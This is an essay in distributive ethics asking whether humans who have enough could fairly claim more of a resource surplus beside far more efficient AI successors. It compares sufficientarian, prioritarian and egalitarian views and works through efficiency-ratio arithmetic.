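# Human claims to more than enough beside far more efficient AI successors: the shift and headroom objections

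## What having enough means, and what is left to divide above it

Sufficientarianism is the view in distributive ethics that what matters most in distributing benefits and burdens is that everyone has enough. The level at which someone has enough is called the threshold, and a person exactly at it has bare sufficiency. Philosophers developed the view for humans, who differ in how much good they get from food, money or schooling, but hardly by factors of a thousand. The differences could be that large if humans came to share the world with AI successors, meaning AI beings with moral status who live beside humans or take over from them. A sufficientarian might then propose a division that looks decent to both sides, in which humans get enough and everything beyond that goes wherever it does the most good. The dispute is over whether humans could fairly ask for more.

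### Frankfurt's doctrine and its rivals

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the doctrine of sufficiency its best-known statement in a 1987 essay and defended it again in his short book *On Inequality* (2015), where he writes, "What is morally important is that each should have enough." Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, applies the doctrine to a world of millionaires and billionaires. Someone there with several million dollars has plenty for a good life but is very poor compared with the billionaires. Frankfurt would reply that this doesn't matter morally unless the billionaires use their money to dominate everyone else. Even then, the evil would be the domination, and the gap in wealth only a means to it. He thinks that people who are upset by poverty are mistaken about what disturbs them, which is that the poor have too little. That would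 be just as bad if nobody were rich.

Frankfurt uses "enough" to mean enough for a good life, well above what it takes to get by, and he treats it as a standard to meet. A person who has enough might still gladly accept more, but she has no active interest in pursuing it. Critics object that this standard depends too much on how people happen to feel. Rondel pairs the tycoon who never has enough because she never stops wanting more with Robert Goodin's example of a sharecropper who is content with debt peonage only because he has not heard about the wages up North. Roger Crisp instead proposed that a compassionate impartial spectator should judge what is enough, and guessed that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. Richard Arneson doubts that anyone can pick out a single level as enough, because lives range from worse to better along a smooth continuum.

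The question of whether humans can claim more than enough beside their AI successors arises wherever the threshold for having enough lies. Less is at stake when the threshold is high, because meeting it uses up more resources before there is any surplus, and a human at that level has less to complain about.

Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, uses two strangers, one starving and one slightly hungry, to distinguish sufficiency from its rivals. A utilitarian feeds the starving one if that produces the larger sum of benefits. An egalitarian feeds him because it narrows the gap between the two. A prioritarian, who holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, feeds him because he is badly off, and would give his meal the same weight if the other stranger did not exist. A sufficientarian feeds him because he is further from having enough.

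So far they agree. Now suppose both strangers have enough, but one lives much better than the other, and a further benefit of fixed size could go to either. The prioritarian gives it to the worse-off stranger because she thinks it matters more there. The egalitarian does the same to shrink the gap, and would see at least some good in the better-off stranger losing something even if nobody else gained it. Whether a sufficientarian has any view here depends on which claims she accepts.

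Casal distinguished two such claims in 2007, and most of the later literature uses her distinction. The positive thesis is that it is especially important that people reach the threshold. The negative thesis is that once everyone has enough, no reasons of equality or priority apply. Rondel points out that only the negative thesis threatens egalitarians, because nearly all of them already agree that people with too little should come first. The negative thesis is also the controversial half of the view, and Casal herself thinks the objections to it are decisive, at least among people of the same generation.

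The negative thesis is appealing in large part because a claim to enough is satiable, meaning that some finite provision can meet it in full. Casal notes that once the stranger has had sufficient food, more food can do him no further nutritional good. There may be other reasons to benefit him, but no sufficientarian reason remains. She contrasts this with a view, known as "kinky" prioritarianism, on which extra benefits abruptly lose weight above the sufficiency threshold but still count for something. That view is incompatible with the negative thesis, because the reasons of priority never stop. For humans beside successors, satiability makes the claim to enough easier to honour but also limits it. A finite amount of resources meets the claim, so others can honour it however much good the same resources would do elsewhere, but the claim gives them no reason to provide more than that amount.

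### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 Robert Nozick described the utility monster, a being who gains enormously more from any sacrifice people make than they lose by it. Anyone who wants only to maximise total utility seems bound to sacrifice everybody to it, and Nozick thought this counted against utilitarianism. Derek Parfit answered ten years later that a life millions of times as good as the best human life is difficult to imagine, but that a large enough population gives the same result without one.

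In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) reject the word "monster" as pejorative and use "super-beneficiaries" for beings who are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They list nine routes by which digital minds might become such beings. One is cheap copying. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a handful of digital minds could outnumber humanity within a fraction of a human lifetime. This is Parfit's route, in which the copies' combined claims can be huge even if no copy lives better than a human.

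Digital minds also need fewer resources to live. A digital mind needs no housing, does not fall ill or age, and can meet many of its wants with virtual goods. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. The efficiency ratio, r, is how many times as much well-being a successor gains as a human from the same resources. If a month is equally good for both, r in this example is 120. If the digital minds' months were a little over eight times as good, r would be 1,000.

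Running faster would let a digital mind turn great wealth into more subjective years of life for itself, which a human can do only within narrow limits. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, given the hardware. The cost of that hardware would at first rise roughly in proportion to speed, so a faster mind would not get its subjective years much cheaper. Its ability to buy more of them still matters to anyone who cares about benefiting beings who already exist and not about creating new ones.

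The fourth route, hedonic range, is more speculative. A few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's future chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or sex act affects those chances as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers designing a mind from scratch would not be under this pressure, and could perhaps give it pleasures at least as intense as the worst pains.

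The argument requires only that successors have a high r and the same moral status as humans. They need not be super-patients, Shulman and Bostrom's term for beings whose interests count for more because of their higher moral status. Many philosophers deny that such beings could exist. The problem also arises for non-utilitarians, since beings who benefit more from public aid or natural resources may have stronger claims to them, and every such claim reduces what humans can defensibly keep.

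How likely super-beneficiaries are is a separate question. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, specialists in AI and AI policy, philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 50% that they will exist by 2050.

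Respondents were much more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created no later than 2040, and to estimate how much of all digital-mind welfare, ten years after that, would come from minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0%. The median was 7.5%, but the mean was 23.1%, because a minority expected such minds to account for a large share. Doubters thought ten years too short for the engineering, saw no commercial reason to build such beings, or suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power. Some questioned whether "1,000 times a human's welfare capacity" means anything. Respondents also gave reasons for higher estimates: hardware is fast, welfare has no known ceiling, and a few super-beneficiaries, if any existed, might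 account for nearly all the welfare.

The sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad warn, which makes its scepticism on this point more striking. But the figures bear on r only loosely, because the question was about capacity per individual, while r is well-being per unit of resources. A mind with 1,000 times the human capacity that also consumes 1,000 times the resources has an r of 1. Some doubters expected developers to prefer many small, cheap systems to a few very large ones, and in that case r could be very high even if no single system were a super-beneficiary in the survey's sense. The worry about meaning is more serious, because if welfare cannot be compared across such different minds, r is undefined and the whole dispute over the surplus rests on a comparison that makes no sense.

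### The standard case

Suppose that every human is exactly at the threshold, every successor is above the threshold for successors, and r is 1,000. A surplus of 100 units of resources remains, and each unit could go to either group. A unit adds 1 to human well-being or 1,000 to the successors', however many units that group has already received. (Real gains would presumably shrink as a group received more.) The numbers of humans and successors stay fixed.

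| Units to humans | Human gain | Successors' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 99,000 | 99,001 |
| 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 50,050 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Enough is measured here as an absolute amount of resources, whereas a share is a fraction of the total. If the total grows fast enough, the amount humans hold can grow even as their share shrinks.

Two people can both accept the negative thesis and disagree completely about this table. One of them considers all four rows equally good, so she has no complaint whether humans get all of the surplus or none of it. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) gives the usual formula, that once people have enough "no further distributive criteria apply", and she takes it literally. Frankfurt's wording in 1987 also fits her view, since he called it "of no moral consequence"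 that some people are richer than others in a world where nobody has too little. On the strictest reading, she should not mind if the surplus is wasted, which is hard to believe when it could have produced 100,000 units of well-being.

The other person maximises. He agrees that equality and priority no longer matter above the threshold, but he still thinks a larger benefit is better than a smaller one. Crisp's sufficientarianism leans this way. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) quotes Crisp as wanting to give priority to the worse off "when, and only when, those worse-off are themselves badly off". Where nobody is badly off, the size of the benefit is the obvious remaining criterion. Timmer observes that a sufficientarian can combine a threshold with almost any rule for the range above it, including a utilitarian one. Under a utilitarian rule, the first row is best and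 humans get nothing more.

The maximiser would choose the first row even at an r of 1.01. A higher r only increases the well-being lost by departing from it. At an r of 1,000, that loss is 999 units for every unit of resources that goes to humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources. Any part of that share above enough is harmless on the indifferent version of the negative thesis and a small waste on the maximising version.

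Much depends on the assumption that the successors are above their own threshold. The positive thesis makes no exception for species, so a successor who lacks enough has the same kind of claim as a human who lacks enough. Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar principle of non-discrimination, on which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. Successors and humans below their thresholds would therefore compete on equal terms, which favours whoever needs fewer resources. If the shortfalls in well-being are the same size and r is 1,000, the resources that bring one human up to the threshold would bring up 1,000 successors. Some sufficientarians, such as Dale Dorsey, whom Timmer cites, rank outcomes first by how many individuals reach the basic minimum. On that ranking, humans would be helped last when there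 is not enough for everyone.

The successors' shortfall might also last. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push towards frequent deletion of obsolete minds, each of which could have lived much longer. A mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed would live Crisp's eighty years, counted subjectively, in about 29 days, but if its owner deleted it after a week, it would have had only about 19 years. And if copying continues without limit, new minds keep arriving with claims of their own, so the claims are not satiable together even though each one is, and no surplus ever appears. The standard case assumes that somebody has solved this problem and that the population has stopped growing.

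### Two objections to stopping at enough

The maximiser holds that, in the standard case, humans have no claim to any of the surplus. The first objection, the shift objection, is that reasons of equality or priority still apply above the threshold, even if they weigh less there than below it. Humans at bare sufficiency are much worse off than the successors, so these reasons support a human claim to some of the surplus.

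The strength of the prioritarian form of this objection depends on the priority exponent, γ, which sets how fast the moral weight of a benefit falls as its recipient's well-being rises. If γ is 0, the worse off get no priority, and the maximiser is right.

The other objection is the headroom objection, which is a descriptive label, not an established term. The objection is that people who have enough still have an interest in room to improve their lives, and someone with only just enough has no such room. Leaving humans at that level neglects this interest, and would do so equally if no successor were better off than they are.

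The word "shift" also names a thesis within sufficientarianism. Shields argues that sufficientarians should hold that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that once they have enough, the reasons for benefiting them further have a different weight but do not vanish. This shift thesis revises sufficientarianism from within and accepts the shift objection to the negative thesis. (Strictly, as Timmer notes, the negative thesis also specifies a shift, the extreme one after which no distributive reasons remain.) The shift thesis does not commit Shields to equality above the threshold; *Why not More Equality?* associates him with agnosticism about such inequalities, as distinct from indifference to them. But a sufficientarian who follows him cannot reject a human claim on the surplus merely because humans have enough, and has to weigh that claim against a gain a thousand times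 as large.

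## Why reasons of equality and priority might continue above the threshold

Philosophers first raised the shift objection about ordinary human societies, using inheritances, job applications and taxes as examples. They usually call it the indifference objection, because someone who accepts the negative thesis stops caring who gets what once everyone has enough.

Nearly everyone accepts that when some people have too little, it matters who gets a benefit as well as how large it is. According to the objection, some of the reasons for this don't depend on anyone's having too little. Egalitarians object when one person is worse off than another through no fault of her own, and prioritarians give more weight to benefiting people who are at a lower level. Both reasons can apply among people who all have plenty. So unless reaching the threshold cancels these reasons, they continue above it and the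 negative thesis is false.

A sufficientarian who denies that these reasons continue above the threshold needs an argument. He can argue that lack was all anyone ever had reason to care about, as Frankfurt does with poverty, or explain how reaching the threshold cancels the other reasons. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, points out that the importance of everyone's having enough does not imply that inequality among people with enough is harmless. Frankfurt stipulates that separately. Accepting his view that poverty is bad because the poor have too little does not commit anyone to a view about how to divide a surplus.

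Casal's 2007 article describes a case in which everyone has enough, but some people are born into wealthy families and get contacts and opportunities along with the money, while others, in a phrase that Knight quotes, "inherit little more than a name". Casal finds this deeply unfair. The unfairness seems to lie in the luck of birth, and it would mostly disappear if the people with less had chosen lives with less money. The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin imagines two people with plenty who apply for the same job, and an employer who rejects one of them because of race or religion. Temkin says that this surely matters. But much of the objection here is to the discrimination, and the sufficientarian Robert Huseby replies that one can reject disrespectful practices without thinking that unequal outcomes are bad in themselves.

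Casal's case applies to successors better than Temkin's does. Humans don't choose to have bodies that need food, housing and medicine, and a successor does nothing to earn a high r. But nobody discriminates against humans merely by building a more efficient mind.

### Fine wine in Beverly Hills

Sufficientarians have cases of their own, and the best known is Crisp's, from 2003. Somebody has fine wine to give away in Beverly Hills, where everyone is well off. The wine can give two units of benefit each to either ten Rich people or 10,000 Super-rich people. At least one kind of prioritarian would have to give it to the Rich because they are worse off, which Crisp calls absurd. He concludes that once people are well enough off, "any prioritarian concern for them disappears entirely".

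Crisp's case is good evidence that a large enough total benefit can outweigh priority, but poor evidence that priority has run out. The Super-rich would gain 20,000 units between them and the Rich 20, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, which happens to be the efficiency ratio in the standard case. A prioritarian could think that a benefit to a Rich person matters 900 times as much as the same benefit to a Super-rich person and still give the wine to the Super-rich. So one can share Crisp's reaction and still believe that the Rich have a great deal of priority.

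Temkin objected to the Beverly Hills setting of Crisp's example, and Knight builds on his objection. The setting makes people think of money and the actual world, although Crisp means well-being and asks them to imagine that nobody else exists. People who are all very rich may well have equal well-being, and then even a prioritarian has no reason to favour the merely Rich. Anyone that rich in a world where millions die preventable deaths also probably has more than he deserves, which makes it hard to care whether he gets the wine.

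Knight's own case leaves out these complications. Only two people exist. Advantaged is at 999 units, which makes her the second most advantaged person who has ever lived, and Most Advantaged is at 1,000. Knight thinks there is slightly more reason to help Advantaged. He then adds that she is one unit behind only because a third party, now dead, racially discriminated against her. With nobody left to blame or stop, Huseby's reply about disrespectful practices no longer helps, and it does seem right to give her the next unit, but that is a judgement about fairness. In the version without the discrimination, the purely prioritarian intuition is faint. A prioritarian would expect it to be faint at such a high level of advantage, while someone who thinks priority has vanished would expect to feel nothing, so the case's value as evidence for priority depends largely on whether one has a faint intuition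 or none.

Benbaji's *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005) relies on the same kind of introspection and reaches the opposite result. He supposes that Bill Gates and Warren Buffett are both extremely well off, but that Buffett is much less well off than Gates, and finds it "utterly implausible" that anyone should give Buffett any priority. A prioritarian can answer that Buffett's priority is real but too small to notice. Benbaji thinks the comparison is irrelevant when both people are that well off. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which view is right by consulting their reactions.

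Benbaji also considers an apparent counterexample to his view, in which Jones and Smith have both led long, happy lives and now need a life-saving treatment. It can give one of them ten more happy years or each of them five. If one man got all ten, the other could reasonably complain. Benbaji accepts this, but says that a man who needs life-saving treatment is badly off now, however good his life has been. He adds that impartiality would in any case forbid an arbitrary choice between the two. He thinks the example of Gates and Buffett illustrates that priority does not apply to luxuries, even ones that improve a life a great deal.

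He thinks luxuries count for something. He draws several priority lines, the highest between good lives and bad ones, so that a benefit matters more for someone whose life is not worth living than for someone whose life is merely bad. When no line separates people, he would distribute benefits as a utilitarian does, by their size and the number of recipients. Humans and successors who have enough are all above the highest line, so a successor's luxuries would count in full. At an r of 1,000, they would outweigh anything the same resources could do for a human who has enough.

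Benbaji concedes that the Gates and Buffett case is inconclusive, because people's reactions to it depend on whether they already believe in a morally special level of well-being. He argues for such a level from needs. Meeting one person's need usually takes precedence over satisfying another's mere desire, but only some needs have this force. Gates needs a private jet if he wants to fly round the world at a moment's notice, but nobody thinks this gives him a claim on others. Benbaji explains the difference by saying that a need matters morally when the person would become badly off if it went unmet. This is a decent argument that such a level exists, but it doesn't show that priority stops there. To show that it does, Benbaji returns to the examples he has called inconclusive.

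He also describes the case that causes sufficientarians the most trouble here. One person lives in heavenly bliss, another is barely above the line, and either could have one more unit. With a single threshold and no priority above it, there is no reason to prefer the person barely above the line. Crisp's answer, as Benbaji reports it in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, is that anyone moved by such a case should raise the threshold until it fits their intuitions. Benbaji thinks this works only for a weak sufficientarian, who gives people less priority the closer they are to the threshold and none once they reach it. Crisp gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below the threshold, and this becomes stranger the higher he sets it, because a small benefit to someone just short of a very good life would outrank large benefits to many people just above.

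Humans who have barely enough beside successors in bliss are in this position. If Crisp's advice is right, anyone who feels that these humans have some claim on the surplus should conclude that the humans don't have enough yet. That gives humans the extra resources by raising the threshold instead of recognizing claims above it. There is also no obvious point at which to stop raising it, since the successors could still be far above the new threshold and the same feeling could return.

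### Shields's shift

Shields keeps the threshold and drops the negative thesis. He says that reaching the threshold brings "a discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight of our reasons" for giving people more. The marginal weight is how strongly those reasons favour giving a person one more unit, given what she already has. Prioritarians think this weight falls as she becomes better off, and they usually think it falls smoothly. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the weight is 10 for someone with nothing. On a smooth view, the weight might drop by 0.05 with every unit, both below and above the threshold, so that it is 5 at level 100, 4.95 at 101 and 4.5 at 110. Shields requires this pattern to break at 100. The weight could level off, start falling much faster, or go straight to zero.

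Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, gives two ways to argue for such a break. One relies on satiable reasons, which stop applying once they are met. The other works even if no reason ever stops applying. For example, one reason might weaken as a person gets more, while another always has a weight of 5. With the figures above, the weakening reason is stronger up to the threshold at level 100, and the constant one is stronger beyond it.

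This second argument gives humans no priority if the constant reason decides matters above 100. An extra unit of well-being then has a weight of 5 both for a human at 100 and for a successor at 10,000, so a gain a thousand times as large for the successor wins as easily as it does on the maximiser's view. Accepting the shift thesis is therefore not enough to give humans anything. They also need a particular kind of principle above the threshold, and *Why not More Equality?* counts utilitarian, prioritarian and egalitarian principles as all compatible with what Shields says.

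Pierre-Étienne Vandamme, who wrote that article, took part in a 2017 symposium on Shields's book *Just Enough*. He distinguishes indifference from agnosticism, which are easy to confuse in practice. Someone who is indifferent to inequalities above the threshold believes that they are not unjust, while an agnostic doesn't know or declines to say. Vandamme thinks an agnostic can have decent practical reasons for leaving the question alone, chiefly that deprivation is more urgent. He also warns that it would be a mistake to ignore the question on the ground that getting everyone to sufficiency will take centuries. In the standard case, everyone already has enough and there are 100 units left to distribute, so an agnostic who has to divide them can't put the question off.

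Vandamme suspects that indifference to inequality above the threshold is sometimes a bias, since well-off people may find it convenient to believe that having enough is sufficient for everyone else. Humans who are worse off than their AI successors may find it convenient to believe the opposite, that priority still matters above the threshold. Those who had no objection to billionaires and adopt this belief only when they are left behind should distrust it for the same reason.

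In reply, Shields agrees that he offers only part of a theory of justice. He says that some principle applies above the threshold and that he is sceptical of indifference, but he doesn't say which principle. Elsewhere in the reply he mentions that he thinks equality in distributions matters. So he sympathises with the shift objection, but his official view does not settle how much of the surplus humans could claim.

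Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, complains that Shields is inconsistent about what changes at the threshold. Sometimes the same reason seems to continue with less weight, and sometimes a different reason seems to replace it. Huseby imagines a perfectly nourished person who could still get a nice tan from more vitamin D. Giving her more would benefit her, but the benefit would have nothing to do with nourishment. If only the weight changes, a human who has enough can still make her old claim in a weaker form, but if the reason changes, she needs a different claim, perhaps one based on fairness.

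Huseby presses the point on autonomy, Shields's main example. If a person can be fully autonomous for all practical purposes, there may be no more autonomy to give her once she is, and the supposed shift then looks like an upper limit. If "sufficient" means less than full autonomy, Shields has to say how much autonomy is enough. Shields answers that a person can have enough autonomy to form her beliefs freely and still gain more, for instance by getting further valuable options. He doesn't think he has to locate the level precisely, since vagueness is acceptable in a moral principle. That is a fair defense of the principle, but the vagueness makes it harder to decide whether humans are already past the level.

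### An upper limit and the illusion of numbers

Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, thinks that Shields has not shown why sufficientarians need a shift. He asks how the reason to bring people up to the threshold trades off against whatever reasons apply above it. If it is one consideration among several, then a person who has enough and has behaved very responsibly might get help before someone who lacks enough, and the positive thesis makes little difference. If it has absolute priority, Shields's view yields the same verdicts he dislikes in other sufficientarian views. Shields accepts the trade-off. He does not believe that there is any disadvantage, however tiny, whose removal matters more than every other possible benefit.

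Nielsen prefers to keep an upper limit, above which nothing that people gain is relevant to justice. He addresses cases that are awkward for this view. In one, the threshold is 5 and there are two possible worlds. All six people are at 5 in the first, while in the second, five of them are at 1,000 and the sixth is still at 5. An upper-limit sufficientarian can't prefer the second world as a matter of justice, even though five people are far better off in it and nobody is worse off.

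Nielsen replies that the example depends on what he calls an illusion of numbers. People at level 5 have a stable income, good health, decent housing, autonomy and good prospects for their children. He says it is meaningless to speak of someone having 200 times the welfare that comes from all that. One can imagine somebody with 200 times the money, but critics of sufficientarianism rarely think money is what ultimately counts.

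Shields replies that if numbers can represent such differences, there is no illusion, and if they can't, it's unclear what it means to call one person better off than another. He finds it odd that numbers should make sense below the threshold but not above it. He also notes that an upper-limit sufficientarian is committed to saying that huge inequalities would not matter even if they were possible, so denying that they are possible doesn't defend the view. Similarly, a utilitarian who is asked about slavery doesn't vindicate his theory by pointing out that slavery wouldn't in fact maximise utility.

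Shields's reply is more pressing for super-beneficiaries, because they are supposed to be the beings Nielsen finds unintelligible. If he is right, the successors' claim is weakened as much as the humans'. A human could no longer complain that she is vastly worse off, but nobody could tell her that the same resources would do a thousand times as much good elsewhere. The maximiser's argument depends on r being meaningful, so an upper-limit sufficientarian who adopts Nielsen's answer can't then give the surplus to the successors on grounds of efficiency.

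### Burdens

The cases so far have been about who should get something extra. Shields also objects, in *Just Enough*, that defenders of an upper limit can't condemn regressive policies, which take more from the worse off than from the better off, when both have enough. Suppose that the threshold is 100, one person is at 150 and another at 1,000, and their city needs to raise 40. It could take the whole sum from the person at 150, who would still have 110. The negative thesis implies that no reason of equality or priority counts against this, but most people would think it unfair. The case is much harder to dismiss than a quarrel over wine, because one person loses something so that a better-off person can keep everything.

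In *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?*, Nielsen (2019) concluded that sufficientarians have no plausible answer to this, although he had defended the upper limit two years earlier. He separated complaints about unequal benefits from complaints about unequal burdens. He argued that sufficientarians who set separate thresholds for different kinds of good handle the complaint about benefits better than those who set several thresholds on one scale. He found no existing version of the view that could handle the complaint about burdens.

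High efficiency makes the problem worse. Suppose a human has 10 units of resources beyond what she needs to have enough, and she and the successors must together give up 10 units for a flood barrier. Taking the units from her would reduce total well-being by 10, while taking them from the successors would reduce it by 10,000, so the maximiser would take all 10 from her. He would take them even if no flood barrier were needed, because moving them to the successors would produce a net gain of 9,990. He would bring any human who started above bare sufficiency down to it. This can be easy to miss in the standard case, where humans start at bare sufficiency and the maximiser seems only to decline to give them more.

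### When somebody still falls short

A sufficientarian might accommodate all of this by letting equality or priority decide matters once everyone has enough, while still giving absolute precedence to getting everyone there. Knight thinks most current sufficientarians give it that precedence, and his main complaint is that the precedence is excessive. One of his four arguments concerns distribution above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100, and three people can have either 200, 200 and 99 or 300, 100 and 100. The totals are 499 and 500, so efficiency hardly bears on the choice. A sufficientarian must choose the second distribution, because it gives everyone enough. Compared with the first, it leaves one person with half as much, gives another 100 more, and gives the person who was short a single extra unit.

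Adding equality or priority at a later stage doesn't help, because those principles don't apply while anyone's having enough is still at stake. Knight therefore regards his objection as more powerful than the indifference objection, which applies only when everyone is sure of having enough.

The problem therefore doesn't arise in the standard case, but it does arise in a similar one. Suppose a successor and a human are at 200 and a newly copied successor is at 99, just below the threshold of 100. The sufficientarian would lower the human to 100 if that raised the new copy to 100, and would not mind if the other successor also rose to 300. While copying continues, a promise to treat humans fairly once everybody has enough might never take effect. Knight responds by giving the threshold great weight but not absolute priority. Shields also rejects absolute priority and can avoid the problem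 in the same way.

### Humans and successors who both have enough

Suppose now that everyone has enough, with humans at the threshold and successors far above it. In the middle column of the table, one unit of well-being can go to either group, so the benefits are equal. In the last column, one unit of resources can go to either group, and it would produce 1 unit of well-being for humans or 1,000 for successors.

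| Position | Weight of humans' being worse off | Equal benefits | Benefits of 1 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, read literally | None | No preference | No preference |
| Crisp, Benbaji | None | No preference | Successors |
| Nielsen's upper limit | None | No preference in justice | No preference in justice |
| Shields | Left open | Depends on the added principle | Depends on the added principle |
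| Prioritarianism | Some, declining as humans gain | Humans | Depends on γ |
| Egalitarianism | Some, while the gap lasts | Humans | Depends on how much equality weighs |

A prioritarian or an egalitarian would give humans the unit when the benefits are equal, and no other view in the table is committed to doing so. The most precise version of the shift objection concerns such cases. Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, whom Knight cites, object that Crisp violates the Pigou–Dalton principle. Under this principle, a pure transfer of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their ranking. In a pure transfer, the recipient gains exactly what the donor loses.

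The Pigou–Dalton principle covers transfers that leave total well-being unchanged. Moving resources from successors to humans at an r of 1,000 loses nearly all of the well-being, so someone could fully accept the principle, agree that Crisp is wrong about Beverly Hills, and still give humans none of the surplus. A prioritarian would give humans even one unit of resources only if a unit of well-being mattered more than 1,000 times as much when it went to a human at the threshold as when it went to a successor.

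## How much priority it takes to outweigh very large gains

The figure of 1,000 in that condition is simply the efficiency ratio, so in general a prioritarian gives a spare unit of resources to a human only if a unit of the human's well-being weighs more than r times as much as a unit of a successor's. The numbers of humans and successors stay fixed. (The arithmetic from here on is this text's own, unless a sentence credits a source.)

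Some prioritarians could never give humans the unit. Suppose one of them thinks that a benefit to a worse-off person can matter at most 50 times as much as the same benefit to a better-off one. She would sooner give a human one extra year of good life than give 49 such years to someone far better off. But if r is 1,000, the human's claim to the spare unit counts for at most 50 and the successor's for 1,000. Because the weight ratio can't exceed 50 however far ahead the successors are, humans lose this unit and every later one.

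Any view that gives benefits one fixed weight below a threshold and another above it has a cap of this kind. Timmer (2022), in *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, quotes an example of Knight's in which the threshold is 100 and a unit of benefit counts for 101 below it and 1 above it. Two people can either have 200 and 99 units or have 100 each. The equal outcome has the higher weighted total, 20,200 against 20,199, so one person forgoes 100 units to bring the other up by one. Knight thinks this gives far too much weight to benefits below the threshold.

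When humans compete with super-beneficiaries for resources, the same weights are too small to secure even the threshold for humans. A unit of resources could raise a human from 99 to 100, which counts for 101, or give 1,000 units of well-being to a successor who already has enough, which counts for 1,000. The weights favor the successor by almost ten to one, so the human is left without enough.

Timmer's own proposal has several thresholds. Benefits to people below the lowest one take absolute precedence over benefits to people above the highest, who have more than enough for a very good life. Near each threshold, benefits to people below it merely weigh more than benefits to people above it. This would secure the lowest threshold for humans against successors above the highest, however efficient those successors were. But benefits to a human already between the lowest and highest thresholds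 get only extra weight, and if that weight is fixed, a high enough r outweighs it.

### The standard formula

For priority to keep up with r, the weight of a benefit has to go on falling towards zero as its recipient becomes better off. The standard prioritarian formula has this feature. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, call it the Atkinson form, and it works by transforming each individual's well-being, w, and adding up the results:

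Total value = the sum of w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or the sum of log w when γ = 1

When the priority exponent, γ, is 0, the formula ranks outcomes by total well-being. At 1/2, it ranks them by the sum of the square roots of everyone's well-being. As γ grows without limit, the formula approaches absolute priority for the worst off. In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim (2022) describe prioritarianism as a family of rules ranging from something close to utilitarianism to something close to absolute priority.

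Under this formula, the weight of a small benefit is w^(−γ). Adler and Treich infer that a small benefit to one person matters K^γ times as much as the same benefit to somebody K times as well off. If a successor is ten times as well off as a human, a small benefit to the successor has a tenth of the weight of the same benefit to the human at γ = 1, and a hundredth at γ = 2.

So the human gets the spare unit if K^γ is greater than r. If r is 1,000, that requires successors to be more than a million times as well off as humans when γ is 1/2, more than 1,000 times when γ is 1, and more than about 32 times when γ is 2.

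Adler and Treich favour this form because multiplying everyone's well-being numbers by the same positive number leaves its verdicts unchanged. A formula without this property behaves as if there were some further fact about well-being beyond levels, differences and ratios, and they find it hard to see what that fact could be.

### Dividing all the resources

Testing one unit at a time assumes everyone's well-being stays at its present level. But each unit given to successors makes them better off, which lowers the weight of the next unit they receive. Finding the best overall division therefore takes a little calculus.

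Suppose there is one successor for every human. Each human gets x units of resources and has a well-being of x. Each successor gets y units and has a well-being of ry. One more unit adds 1 to a human's well-being, at a weight of x^(−γ), so its value is

x^(−γ)

The same unit adds r to a successor's well-being, at a weight of (ry)^(−γ), so its value is

r × (ry)^(−γ) = r^(1−γ) × y^(−γ)

If one of these values is higher, moving some resources in that direction is an improvement. At the best division they are therefore equal:

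x^(−γ) = r^(1−γ) × y^(−γ)

Multiplying both sides by y^γ gives

(y/x)^γ = r^(1−γ)

and taking the γ-th root gives

y/x = r^((1−γ)/γ)

The human share of all resources is 1/(1 + y/x).

Economists know this problem from intergenerational saving. Adler and Treich model a present generation that can consume its resources or invest them for a later generation of the same size. If well-being is proportional to consumption, their solution has the same form, with the growth of the investment in place of r. They find it unpalatable that a utilitarian might cut present consumption to a very low level to benefit richer people later. They think prioritarianism can better avoid this, because a higher γ brings the generations closer to equality.

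| γ | Human share at r = 1,000 | Human share at r = 1,000,000 | Successor's well-being as a multiple of a human's, at r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
| 2/3 | 3.1% | 0.1% | about 31,600 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 99.9% | about 32 |

Humans get something at any γ above 0, because the weight of their benefits grows without limit as their well-being approaches zero. But at γ = 0.1 and an r of 1,000, their share is only about one part in 10^27.

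The amount of well-being lost by giving priority to the worse off also varies enormously with γ. If each pair of one human and one successor has 100 units of resources, the largest possible total is 100,000 units of well-being, all of it the successor's. The division for γ = 1/2 falls short of that total by about 0.1%. At γ = 1 the pair has 50,050 units between them, and at γ = 2 only about 3,160. So a prioritarian with a γ of 2 would forgo nearly 97% of the achievable well-being to leave the successor 32 times as well off as the human instead of much further ahead.

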